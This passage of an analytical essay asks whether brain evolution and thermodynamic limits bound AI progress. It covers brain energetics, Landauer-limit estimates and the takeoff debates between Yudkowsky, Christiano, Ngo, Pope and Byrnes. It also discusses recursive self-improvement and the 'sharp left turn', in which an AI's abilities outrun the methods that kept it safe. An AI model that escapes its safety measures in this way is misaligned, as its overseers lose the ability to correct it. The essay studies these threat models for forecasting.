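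For the argument about machines, the energy a slightly larger brain needs matters more than which hominins cooked which foods. Ten percent more neurons would need another 52 kcal a day, which would take 13 minutes to get at the primate feeding rate and six at 500 kcal an hour. An adult could surely spare six minutes if the larger brain were much use. These figures are averages, though, and orangutans lose weight when fruit is scarce, so the extra energy might have mattered in a famine. Even so, adults' food supply seems a poor explanation for why brains stopped at their present size.

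### Birth and childhood

Large brains place a greater burden on mothers and children. Smithsonian's *Timing of Childbirth Evolved to Match Women's Energy Limits* describes the traditional account, the obstetric dilemma, which holds that human babies are born early because efficient upright walking requires a narrow pelvis, while a large brain requires a large head. At birth, their brains are less than 30 percent of adult size, the least developed of any primate's.

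Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues disputed this in *Metabolic hypothesis of human altriciality* (2012), where "altriciality" means helplessness at birth. Human pregnancy seems short only compared with how much the brain has yet to grow. Across mammals, the mother's body size predicts how long pregnancy lasts and how large the newborn will be. In a University of Rhode Island release, Holly Dunsworth says that birth comes when the mother cannot put any more energy into the fetus. In Scientific American's *How to Apply an Evolutionary Hypothesis about Gestation to Your Pregnancy*, she adds that there is little evidence that wider hips make walking or running harder.

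Dunsworth's critics have a point too. A researcher named Webb objects in Discover's *Scientists Debate Why Childbirth Is So Brutal* that the length of pregnancy is irrelevant, because human babies are unusually helpless however long they spend in the womb. Dunsworth herself, writing for SAPIENS, accepts that the birth canal limits the size of a fetus, though perhaps not only in humans.

Machines escape the limit on brain size at birth, whether it is set by the mother's pelvis or her metabolism. But neither directly limits the size of the adult brain. If a newborn's brain is 30 percent of an adult's 1,350 g, it weighs about 405 g, and the remaining 945 g grows after birth. The same newborn's brain could in principle reach 1,800 g, a third more than the current adult size, if it grew faster or for longer. The child would then be born with 22 percent of its adult brain size instead of 30, and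 would be difficult to keep alive and fed.

A newborn's brain already uses 65 percent of the body's resting energy, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, and Mahon gives about the same figure for children of four or five. According to the maternal energy hypothesis, the energy a mother can supply early in her child's life limits how large its brain can become. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* finds this idea well supported for humans and the large-brained apes, although no single explanation works for all mammals.

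Isler explains in Medical Xpress (2011) that an ape mother, who gets no help, can raise a baby only every five to eight years. She and van Schaik credit shared childcare with getting humans past the gray ceiling on brain size. Sharing childcare also let humans have babies more often.

Training a large AI model resembles a childhood in that it takes a great deal of energy and time. But developers can copy the trained model as often as they like, whereas every child has to grow a brain and learn to speak from the beginning.

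### What would a larger brain have been worth?

There is decent evidence that burdens like these have limited the size of primate brains. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel mention that orangutans on Borneo have smaller braincases than those on Sumatra, where the food is better. Isler and van Schaik, in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, suggest that if larger brains are useful to nearly all primates in one way or another, primates may differ in brain size mainly because some are better than others at avoiding the burdens. That condition is a reasonable assumption in a theory of why primates differ, but because the theory assumes that larger brains are useful, it can't be used as proof of this in an argument about AI.

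Aiello argues that a richer diet was a "prime releaser" of brain growth, because it removed an obstacle, but not necessarily a "prime mover", something that made larger brains an advantage. Cheap electricity is a releaser for AI because it allows developers to build enormous machines, but it doesn't make those machines clever.

Suppose human brains stopped growing because the disadvantages of a larger brain outweighed its benefits. The benefits could have been small for different reasons, which have different implications for machines.

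| Situation when brains stopped growing | If food became plentiful and birth easy | If a machine had far more hardware |
|---|---|---|
| More brain would have added useful ability, but the costs were too high | Brains would grow | Ability would rise |
| More brain would have added ability, but the ability would not have led to more children | Brains would change little | Ability would rise |
| More brain would have added almost no ability | Brains would change little | Ability would rise little without a better design |

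The usual argument assumes the first row is correct. It could also hold under the second, since machines don't need to have children. Greater intelligence may not help a hunter once the herd is gone, but a machine can apply it to another problem. If the third row is correct, lifting the limits on brain growth would achieve very little.

One gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, equals the power of 50 million brains at 20 watts each. Suppose that ability rises with power raised to some exponent. With an exponent of 0.9, 50 million times the power gives about 8.5 million times the ability. With 0.5 it gives about 7,000 times, and with 0.1 only about six times. Such multiples of ability have no agreed meaning, but the spread shows that we can infer little about ability from a power supply without knowing the exponent.

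Fifty million brains also differ from one enormous brain. A population the size of South Korea's can build ships and run hospitals, but it can't necessarily have an insight that is beyond its cleverest citizen. Yudkowsky describes a pessimistic scenario in which millions of copies of John von Neumann achieve only logarithmically more than one. An AI that reinvested its gains in hardware would then soon stall. He doesn't expect this, but his argument about reinvestment needs the scenario to be false, and the fact that machines don't have to fit through a birth canal doesn't show that it is.

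The comparison also assumes that chips can do as much thinking per watt as brains. Stiefel and Coggan (2023) argue in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence* that present chips are orders of magnitude less efficient than brains, and that their power use will prevent superintelligence. If a machine needed a thousand times a brain's power to do the same work, a gigawatt would support the equivalent of 50,000 brains instead of 50 million. Their conclusion about superintelligence is too strong because it rests on present chips, which engineers can improve. But machines still have an energy limit, even if it has nothing to do with food.

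### Evidence that could tell the cases apart

If the demands of food, birth and childcare were all that limited brain size, as in the first row, brains should grow when those demands ease. Hominin brains did grow as diets improved and childcare became a shared task, which fits the first row. But this happened while brains were still growing, and what matters for AI is the situation where growth stopped. Human brains have probably shrunk since the Ice Age, despite the invention of farming. This is only weak evidence against the first row, because farming mostly fed more people rather than feeding each person better. Caesarean sections and reliable food now ease the old demands for many families. If larger heads became more common over many generations as a result, that would be good evidence that birth or food had been the obstacle, but a few decades are far too short to tell.

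Measurements of living people are more direct evidence on the third row. Siblings with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests, so ability doesn't seem to have levelled off at the present average. A study of many more people with very large, healthy brains could show whether the effect fades among them, as it may in Nave and colleagues' data.

Larger brains would probably also become less efficient, even with unlimited food. In *The Limits of Intelligence*, the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin doubts that brain function has a hard limit and thinks "a law of diminishing returns" more likely. As brains grow, wiring takes up a larger share of their volume, leaving a smaller share for the parts of cells that do the computing. *The Possible Role of Body Temperature in Modulating Brain and Body Sizes* adds that cognition also depends on how a brain divides into modules and connects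 them.

Developers can train the same AI design with ten times the computing power and measure the difference. Brain evolution provides no such controlled comparison. Greenblatt's comparisons of AI models suggest a gain of about one standard deviation per tenfold increase in computing power. That figure has weaknesses, but it is evidence that more hardware improves machines, and this evidence doesn't depend on why human brains stopped growing.

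## The claim that the brain is already near physical limits

Data centres don't face the limits that food and birth place on brains, but they obey the same physics. If evolution had already brought the brain close to what physics allows, removing those limits would matter less. Cannell takes roughly this view of hardware in *Brain Efficiency*. He argues that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine could be on 10 watts, so engineers who match it will have used up most of the available improvement. By contrast, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that better chips could raise effective compute by about six orders of magnitude, and better software by about thirteen.

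Cannell's conclusion is mainly about the speed of AI takeoff. If the brain fell six orders of magnitude short of practical limits, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching it, and an intelligence explosion might achieve that progress in much less time. If the brain is near the limits, takeoff should be slower. He has used the argument against Yudkowsky, who puts the brain's energy use at about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum.

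### Why neurons are hard to improve

The journalist Douglas Fox described the biological limits in a 2011 article for Scientific American. Faster signals and more neurons, or more tightly packed ones, could each improve a brain, but each change has a drawback.

More neurons take up more space, so signals have farther to go. A thicker axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's output, conducts faster, but speed rises only with the square root of width. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes the signal only about 40 percent faster. If a brain became twice as wide, signals would have to travel twice as fast to cross it in the same time, which would take axons four times as thick. Each axon would use four times as much energy per centimetre and be twice as long, so it would use eight times as much energy in total.

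Species with larger brains compromise on both signal delay and connectivity. Their axons are thicker, but not by enough to prevent longer delays, and each neuron connects to a smaller share of the others. Large brains partly make up for this by dividing into specialised areas with few long links between them. Those links seem to matter a good deal, since people with the most direct routes between brain areas tend to have higher IQs.

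Noise limits how thin axons can be, and so how tightly neurons can be packed. Neurons produce their signals with ion channels, protein valves that let charged atoms through the cell membrane. These channels are so small that random thermal motion can open them. Stiffer channels would open by accident less often but would take more energy to operate, so neurons use many loose ones, and most accidental openings have no effect. But a thin axon has room for few channels, and Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that below a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres, a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably already fire about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would fire more than a hundred.

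Evolution has probably made axons about as thin as they can usefully be. But this limit applies to neurons, which engineers don't have to use. Laughlin (2013), in *The influence of metabolic energy on neural computation*, describes brains as needing to work well with "feeble neurons" that can handle little energy. Transistors are noisy too, but engineers can replace them with another device.

### The Landauer limit

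One limit does apply to both neurons and transistors. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always gives off heat. A bit is stored in something that can be in either of two states. To erase it, a device forces that thing into one particular state, whichever it was in before. The laws of thermodynamics don't let the lost information simply vanish, so it passes into the surroundings as heat. The least energy this can take is

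$$E_{\min} = kT\ln 2$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin, and $T$ is the temperature in kelvins. At a room temperature of 300 K this comes to $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. One joule can therefore erase at most about $3 \times 10^{20}$ bits.

To apply this to chips, Davidson and colleagues had to decide how many bits an arithmetic operation erases. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one loses 8 bits, and the intermediate steps lose a few more. They rounded the total to 10. The ceiling is then $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations per joule, compared with about $10^{13}$ for chips in early 2025:

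$$\frac{3 \times 10^{20} / 10}{10^{13}} = 3 \times 10^{6}$$

That is a gap of about 6.5 orders of magnitude, which they report as roughly six.

They expect much less from chips of the present kind, using an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of a further 200-fold improvement, or about two orders of magnitude. Cannell thought the graphics processors (GPUs) of 2021, the type of chip that trains most AI models, were one or two orders of magnitude from their practical limits. So the two sides nearly agree about conventional chips. The other four orders of magnitude would have to come from a new kind of hardware.

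Later work has not reduced the estimated gap. *The Price of Remembering* (2026) puts the Landauer minimum for one bit eight to nine orders of magnitude below the energy current hardware uses per operation. The equivalent figure from Davidson and colleagues is 7.5 orders of magnitude, before they allow for ten erasures per operation.

The Landauer limit also applies only when a machine erases information, so it is not quite a limit on computation. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use less energy. Few specialists expect reversible computing to become practical soon. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert says that today's statistical physicists regard it as a non-starter.

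### Where the brain falls on the scale

To place the brain on the same scale, we would need to know how many operations it performs per second, and nobody knows how to measure that. Joe Carlsmith compared four ways of estimating it for Open Philanthropy. In a summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, he explains why he is pessimistic about how robust any of them can be.

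Davidson and colleagues assume that a person's brain performs $10^{24}$ operations in a lifetime of learning. Over 30 years, or about a billion seconds, that is $10^{15}$ operations per second. At 20 watts, the brain would then perform $5 \times 10^{13}$ operations per joule, about five times as many as a chip from early 2025 but nearly six orders of magnitude below the Landauer limit. Yudkowsky's figure for the gap between the brain and the limit, a factor of half a million, is close to this.

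Other estimates vary widely. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, cites a simple neuron model in which each spike loses about one bit of information. With 100 billion neurons each firing about once a second, that is $10^{11}$ bits a second. He also cites published estimates with a median of $10^{18}$ operations a second. Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, estimate $6.24 \times 10^{18}$. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) gives $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ simple logical operations a second for the cortex alone.

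The table shows the minimum power each amount of activity would require at body temperature, and how far that is below 20 watts. The number of bits erased per operation is an assumption.

| Assumed activity per second | Bits erased each time | Minimum power | Orders of magnitude below 20 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{11}$ spikes | 1 | 0.0000000003 watts | 10.8 |
| $10^{15}$ operations | 10 | 0.00003 watts | 5.8 |
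| $10^{18}$ operations | 10 | 0.03 watts | 2.8 |
| $6.24 \times 10^{18}$ operations | 128 | 2.4 watts | 0.9 |
| $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ logical operations | 1 | 3.6 watts | 0.7 |

Depending on how many operations it is assumed to perform, the same 20-watt brain can look almost perfectly efficient or seem to use tens of billions of times more energy than it needs. Sandberg comments that assuming a number of operations and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want".

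The estimates that put the brain near the limit are the least convincing. Ma and Guo conclude that the brain is 79 percent efficient by comparing their minimum of 2.4 watts with the roughly 3 watts the brain uses for computing and communication. An earlier version of the work, *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), derives the minimum by treating each operation as high-precision arithmetic that erases 128 bits, though nothing suggests that neurons do such arithmetic. The operation count is a maximum, which they extrapolated from simulations of far smaller networks. Ma and Guo call the resulting minimum a rough reference, yet they also treat the brain's closeness to it as support for their operation count. That reasoning is circular unless there is a separate reason to expect the brain to be near the limit.

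Landauer's principle is more useful for ruling out very high operation counts than for estimating the true one. The physicist Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that applying it is a bit like using the world's population to cap the number of fraudulent votes in a US election. The cap is correct, but the true number could be far lower.

Researchers can estimate how much energy neurons use per bit of information, which avoids guessing how many operations the brain performs. *Brain activity and cognition* cites work on blowflies, whose visual neurons use about $5 \times 10^{-14}$ joules per bit, some 17 million times the Landauer minimum. Karbowski (2024), in *Information Thermodynamics*, gives figures that work out to about 140,000 times the minimum for sending a bit through a synapse and about seven million times for storing one there during learning. These figures come from particular cells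 and tasks, but they are a better guide than the operation counts, and they put neurons five to seven orders of magnitude above the limit.

### Cannell's case for a higher minimum

Cannell's operation count is close to the one Davidson and colleagues use. He assumes about $2 \times 10^{14}$ synapses, each active about once every two seconds, and counts each event as one to ten operations. That gives $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ operations a second. He gets a different answer because he thinks each operation needs far more energy than Landauer's formula implies.

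His first reason is reliability. He measures energy in electronvolts (eV), a unit suited to single electrons. The Landauer minimum is about 0.02 eV. By his figures, a switch that uses only this much energy gives the wrong result almost half the time. At 0.1 eV it fails about 1 percent of the time, and at 1 eV, about 50 times the minimum, errors are extremely rare.

He also argues that synapses work with graded signals, which take many charged particles to represent accurately. To match the precision of 8-bit arithmetic, a synapse needs about 100,000 charged particles at 0.1 eV each, or 10,000 eV per operation. For the whole brain, this is roughly 0.1 to 1 watt.

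Wiring adds about as much again. Cannell treats a wire as a chain of segments, each about a nanometre long, that all lose energy when a bit passes. His figures imply that the brain has about a million kilometres of axons and other fibres, carrying around 10 bits a second. This takes about 1 watt if the signals are reliable and 0.1 watts if they are noisy. He puts the brain's power budget at 10 watts, so he concludes that it is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for something its size.

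In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous blogger DaemonicSigil answers each step of Cannell's argument. A reliable bit needs a large energy barrier, but a device could recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Physics doesn't require graded signals either, and a digital device could multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 eV, at least 10,000 times less than Cannell's figure. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

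Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which don't recover this energy, and that both brains and current chips are of this type. Light can carry signals with little loss, but he thinks optical parts are too bulky for the short connections inside a chip, and he considers superconducting wires impractical. He did accept that he should speak of limits for "conventional computation". *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* restates his position as a similarly narrow claim about practical 10-watt computers.

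DaemonicSigil is right about thermodynamics, and the narrower claim about practical limits is much less useful for setting a ceiling. A thermodynamic limit would apply to any future engineer, including an AI, but a practical limit applies only to those without a better method, so it is evidence about the next few years of hardware. Cannell was mostly concerned with that period and wanted to show that an AI could not suddenly become millions of times more efficient on the chips it already had.

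### How much the brain spends on communication

Cannell's emphasis on wiring fits what neuroscientists have found. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, divided the cortex's energy use between computation, in which a neuron combines its inputs, and communication, in which it sends the result elsewhere. They put computation at 0.2 watts and long-distance communication at over 20 times as much. The revised version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* (2021), puts computation at 0.1 watts and communication at 3.5 watts, or 35 times as much.

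Even the small part they count as computation uses about $10^8$ times the ideal minimum. An earlier paper, *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit* (Levy, Berger and Fleidervish, 2014), helps to explain the excess. A neuron fires when its inputs raise its voltage by about 16 millivolts. Charging the cell membrane by that much takes $2.7 \times 10^{-13}$ joules. If each spike conveys 6 bits, the energy per bit is about 17 million times the Landauer minimum, or over a billion times once inhibitory signals and leaks are included.

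Levy and colleagues then separated the work of moving charge through the cell from the final step, in which the last few inputs make the neuron fire. They attribute 99.998 percent of the energy to moving charge and predict that the final step runs close to the thermodynamic limit. Evolution may therefore have nearly perfected one step in a neuron that wastes a great deal of energy elsewhere, and the brain as a whole could be far from the limit even if that step is near it.

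Moving information also takes a lot of energy in chips. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an example in which fetching two numbers from memory takes about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. In both brains and chips, the largest energy savings would come from moving less information or moving it a shorter distance. Cannell's calculation assumes the brain's existing layout, and he says the layout's efficiency is a separate question.

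Cannell does consider a smaller brain, which would need shorter wires. He estimates that the brain is probably about ten times wider than it has to be, but a brain a tenth as wide would have only a hundredth of the surface for losing heat. A commenter on DaemonicSigil's article objected that Cannell had calculated the temperature as if the brain cooled only by radiating heat, when blood carries the heat away, and a machine could use a coolant much colder than blood. Cannell doubted that a small device could hold enough coolant and pointed out that refrigeration also takes energy.

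### What the software estimate rests on

The thirteen orders of magnitude for software are much less certain than the six for chips. Davidson and colleagues describe their work as a rough research note and say they have less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions.

They first compared the computation used to train an AI model with the computation a human uses to learn. Writing before OpenAI released GPT-6, they assumed that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which put GPT-6's training at $10^{29}$ operations. They estimated that a human lifetime takes $10^{24}$. If each operation were equally useful in both, software would have to become 100,000 times more efficient to learn with as few operations as a person does.

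They then estimated how far software could surpass the brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and much of what they learn from is of poor quality. The brain's learning methods also have to work in living tissue, and evolution found them by blind search. Davidson judged that improving on these points could add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude. The total is therefore 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

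| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bits that one joule can erase | $3 \times 10^{20}$ | Physical law |
| Bits erased per operation | 10 | Rough judgement |
| Operations per joule in early 2025 | $10^{13}$ | Performance of actual chips |
| Operations in a lifetime of learning | $10^{24}$ | Judgement about the brain |
| Operations to train GPT-6 | $10^{29}$ | Extrapolation from earlier models |
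| Software improvement beyond the brain | 4 to 12 orders of magnitude | Judgement |

None of the software figures measures how much improvement is possible. Five of the thirteen orders of magnitude would only bring machines level with the brain. The 4 to 12 orders are the part relevant to how far machines could surpass humans, and they have the weakest support.

This estimate also depends on how many operations the brain performs per second, which is uncertain. If the number is $10^{18}$ instead of $10^{15}$, a lifetime takes $10^{27}$ operations, and AI software starts only two orders of magnitude behind the brain instead of five. The brain's hardware would also be three orders of magnitude closer to the Landauer limit.

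Cannell thinks there is less room for improvement in the brain's software, though he calls this argument "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware. His best evidence is from vision. People recognise what they see in a tenth of a second to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps of neural processing, so the brain can't be taking many unnecessary steps. He also estimates that AlphaZero needed about 40,000 games of Go to reach the level of a human champion, about as many as a professional plays in ten years.

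These comparisons suggest that the brain learns well, but they don't rule out a system that learns better. Cannell sets aside tasks such as multiplying large numbers, where he accepts that the brain is very inefficient. He also doesn't assess the methods people learn for doing science or designing algorithms, the abilities that matter most in forecasts of an intelligence explosion.

### Efficiency per joule and total ability

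Even if the brain were perfectly efficient, a larger machine with the same efficiency and more power could do more computing. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI could use about 100 times its present share of the world's electricity, and that solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these would allow roughly five orders of magnitude more computing without any improvement in chips or software.

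Cannell's own figures allow for machines that think much faster than people. He calculates that an electronic copy of the brain, running on hardware as efficient as neurons, would use about 10 watts at the brain's speed. A copy running a thousand times faster would use about 10 kilowatts, which a small data centre could easily supply, and would give off heat about as intensely as a current GPU. At a million times the brain's speed, a copy of the same size would become hotter than the surface of the sun. Cannell expects speed to be the biggest advantage of digital minds, and he says he does not believe that humans are near the cap on intelligence.

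Machines could also match the brain's abilities before they match its efficiency, because a developer willing to pay for the electricity can run an inefficient machine. AI could therefore reach human level while hardware still has much room to improve, contrary to what Cannell assumes.

Operations per joule are also a poor guide to how much energy a task requires, because a better method may need far fewer operations. Sandberg gives the example of sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. In an hour, a 20-watt brain uses 72,000 joules. Even if a 100-watt processor took a hundred microseconds, it would use 0.01 joules, about seven million times less. The processor may do less computing per joule than the brain, but it handles the list directly, while a person has to read, remember and compare the items one by one. Sorting is an unusually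 easy case for a computer, and nobody knows how much of science or engineering would allow savings of that size.

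## The threshold between chimpanzees and humans

A human brain is three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's, and humans have been to the moon. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue from this contrast that intelligence has at least one threshold, where a small change in brains brings a much higher level of ability. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and humans have no extra "engineering" module that would explain spaceflight. Our ancestors' brains also grew gradually. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if gradual growth could produce such a large difference in ability between species, the same could probably happen with AI.

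Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know what the threshold was. It could have been communication, abstract thought, or several abilities that each had to be good enough before they worked together. Since nobody knows, nobody can measure how far AI is from a similar point. They write that a model three or four times larger might reach that point, but that getting there might instead take a new design and a decade of research.

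AI models have already grown by much more than hominin brains did. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), GPT-3 had 175 billion, and GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate. That is about a 1,200-fold increase, or more than five successive 3.5-fold increases, each as large as the step from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's. The models improved enormously over that range, helped by more data and better training, but evidently not every 3.5-fold increase brings a leap like the human one.

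The link between brain size and IQ among living people is also far too weak to explain how much more capable humans are than chimpanzees. A threshold somewhere between the two species could explain the mismatch, but so could causes other than brain size.

### How a chain reaction crosses a threshold

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate thresholds with nuclear fission, as Yudkowsky did in 2013. Let $k$ be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. One neutron leads to $k$ neutrons in the next round, $k^2$ in the round after that, and so on. Call the total $T$:

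$$T = 1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots$$

Multiplying $T$ by $k$ gives the same series without its first term, so $kT = T - 1$. For any $k$ below 1, therefore,

$$T = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

The sum is 10 when $k = 0.9$ and 100 when $k = 0.99$. If $k$ is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit.

| $k$ | Total neutrons after 10 rounds | Total after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 100 |
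| 1.01 | 10.5 | 2.1 million and rising |

Raising $k$ from 0.99 to 1.01 takes only a little more uranium, and each atom splits exactly as before. After ten rounds the two reactions still look similar, but the one at 0.99 will die out and the one at 1.01 will keep growing as long as there is fuel.

Growth past the threshold can be slow or fast, depending on how far $k$ exceeds 1 and how long each round takes. Yudkowsky describes the first reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Its $k$ was 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes. Growth was that slow because a small share of the neutrons emerged late, from atoms that had already split. If all the neutrons had emerged at once, the same $k$ would have doubled the output every tenth of a second.

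For AI, $k$ is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky thinks that if $k$ is below 1, self-improvement will stall. If it is slightly above 1, AI might speed up the world economy gradually, much as earlier technologies did. If it is far above 1 and each round of improvement is short, an AI could improve very quickly. He suggests that adding a lot of hardware could raise an existing design's $k$ from below 1 to above 1, but he sees little hope of estimating how likely this is.

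He also says in a footnote that he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. The chain reaction shows that a smooth change in a cause can produce an abrupt change in its effect, but it doesn't show that intelligence behaves this way. In the threshold argument, the evidence for that comes mostly from chimpanzees and humans.

### What natural selection was rewarding

The best-known reply comes from Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*. He points out that natural selection put little pressure on chimpanzees to invent technology, do science or build on one another's knowledge. Simple changes may therefore have existed that would have made them much better at these things, but that selection did not favour. Once circumstances changed and selection did favour them, progress could be very rapid. Similarly, a rower who takes up cycling after years of training may improve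 at it very quickly, even though their fitness has grown steadily.

AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness throughout. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly, with very powerful AI arriving before incredibly powerful AI. He gives two reasons why natural selection could fail to favor something as valuable as human intelligence. It doesn't favor traits for benefits that only distant descendants will receive. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on their knowledge, even if their group gains a lot.

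Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be fast. He defines it as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, while an economy growing at 3 percent a year takes 23 years to double. Yudkowsky doesn't expect the four-year doubling to come first. They disagree about the speed and smoothness of AI progress, and neither argument here depends on where that progress would end.

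Christiano also uses probability to limit how strongly the human leap supports a threshold in intelligence. Suppose his account of evolution has a 50 percent chance of being right and, if right, makes the leap certain even without a threshold. Then the leap had at least a 50 percent chance of happening without one. Its probability with a threshold is at most 100 percent, so seeing the leap can at most double the odds that a threshold exists. If his account has only a 10 percent chance of being right, the odds could rise as much as tenfold.

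### Would developers overlook a simple improvement?

According to Issawiki's *Changing selection pressures argument*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave Christiano's argument that name in 2020 and split it into two claims. He put the probability at 50 percent that simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and at 30 percent that developers will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement to AI. If the claims are independent, his estimates imply a 15 percent chance that both are true. Ngo nevertheless moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he thought the debate left out most of what matters.

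One reason for his doubts is that culture may be nearly useless without certain other abilities. If each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through an average of ten people before it is lost. At 95 percent, the average is twenty. These averages follow from the chain-reaction formula, with $k$ as the chance of correct copying. The benefit of culture would then rise steeply at some point even if selection had been favouring culture all along. Developers who aimed directly at a similar ability in AI could see the same steep rise.

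Ngo also doubts that developers are so thorough. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's critical book *Perceptrons*. If researchers discover a neglected idea only after computing power has become plentiful, they can apply it on a large scale at once, causing a larger jump than it would have caused earlier. Developers may also be unable to specify the ability they want and so train AI on whatever is easy to measure, which would make their aim less direct than Christiano assumes.

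Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that a simple change to a chimpanzee could have brought enormous gains. Christiano thinks natural selection hadn't produced such a change because it wasn't selecting for those gains. Yudkowsky thinks the important fact is that such changes exist.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written discussion between the two, Yudkowsky argues that chimpanzees can't build a nuclear plant because they aren't general enough. The job requires chemistry, metallurgy and much else that no ancestor of chimpanzees or humans ever practised. Human brains evolved for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting other humans, yet they can learn all of it. Natural selection had time to add only a limited number of genes, so, he argues, a fairly small addition to a chimpanzee's brain must be able to open up a huge range of new subjects. An AI developer might come across a similar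 addition.

Yudkowsky concedes that generality should increase along a different curve when people aim for it. But he accuses Christiano of arguing from ignorance, because a difference between evolution and AI development doesn't show that AI progress will be smooth. Yudkowsky is right about that, and Christiano's reply is best read as weakening the evidence for a jump. Yudkowsky's own evidence is also limited, because it shows only that a small change to one kind of primate brain could bring great generality. It doesn't show whether AI systems, which differ greatly from primate brains, are close to any such change.

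### Pope's case against using evolution at all

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), AI researcher Quintin Pope goes further than Christiano, arguing that the human leap had a specific cause that AI development lacks. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly become much more general and the methods that kept it safe stop working.

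Animals learn throughout their lives, but by his account nearly all of that learning is lost when they die, and only genetic change carries over. If a brain updates itself twice a second, as he supposes, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if humans pass on only a ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. On this account, the human leap came when culture stopped most of this learning from being lost.

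The 100,000 figure is only a rough guide, because it assumes one update to a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of natural selection, and nobody has measured the value of either. But Pope's argument requires only a very large imbalance between learning and inheritance, which probably existed.

AI developers have no comparable amount of wasted learning to recover, he argues. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, not millions of small ones that they then delete. They do train each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together would have used $1/10 + 1/100 + \dots$, or one ninth, as much as the newest. Reusing all that work perfectly would therefore add only about 11 percent.

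Readers of Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* objected that many animals pass on what they learn. Young lions, for example, watch adults hunt. If a little transmission were enough to set off runaway growth, other species should have civilizations too. The readers concluded that something else must have changed in humans, and they thought nobody knew what it was. This objection undermines Pope's claim to have identified the cause, and it equally undermines any attempt to predict AI from the same event.

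Pope thinks a fast takeoff could still happen if AI systems did AI research or kept improving their own training data. In a reply to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he said he objects both to treating the human leap as evidence for an AI leap and to continuing to use evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that Pope's account leaves out part of what made humans successful. To make scientific progress, people have to judge which ideas are good and keep building on those, as well as come up with ideas and pass them on. Mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data. Byrnes thought in January 2025 that publicly available models couldn't yet do this in an open-ended way, partly because no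 AI had proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own. AI has since proved such conjectures, but most subjects lack the exact tests that mathematics has for a proof.

Byrnes expects that an AI able to judge and build on ideas in any subject would go far beyond existing human knowledge. He thinks this would probably take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. He agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of how people will build AI. His proposed threshold therefore depends on what AI systems can do, and researchers could test it without settling what happened to hominins.

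### The long wait for farming

If hominins crossed a threshold, its effects were slow to appear. Stone tools date from about 600,000 years before the first phase of brain growth in Gingerich's fossil series. *Homo sapiens* appeared roughly 1.7 million years after that growth began, and took nearly 300,000 more years to start farming. The leap consisted of several widely separated changes, although it looks sudden compared with the history of life.

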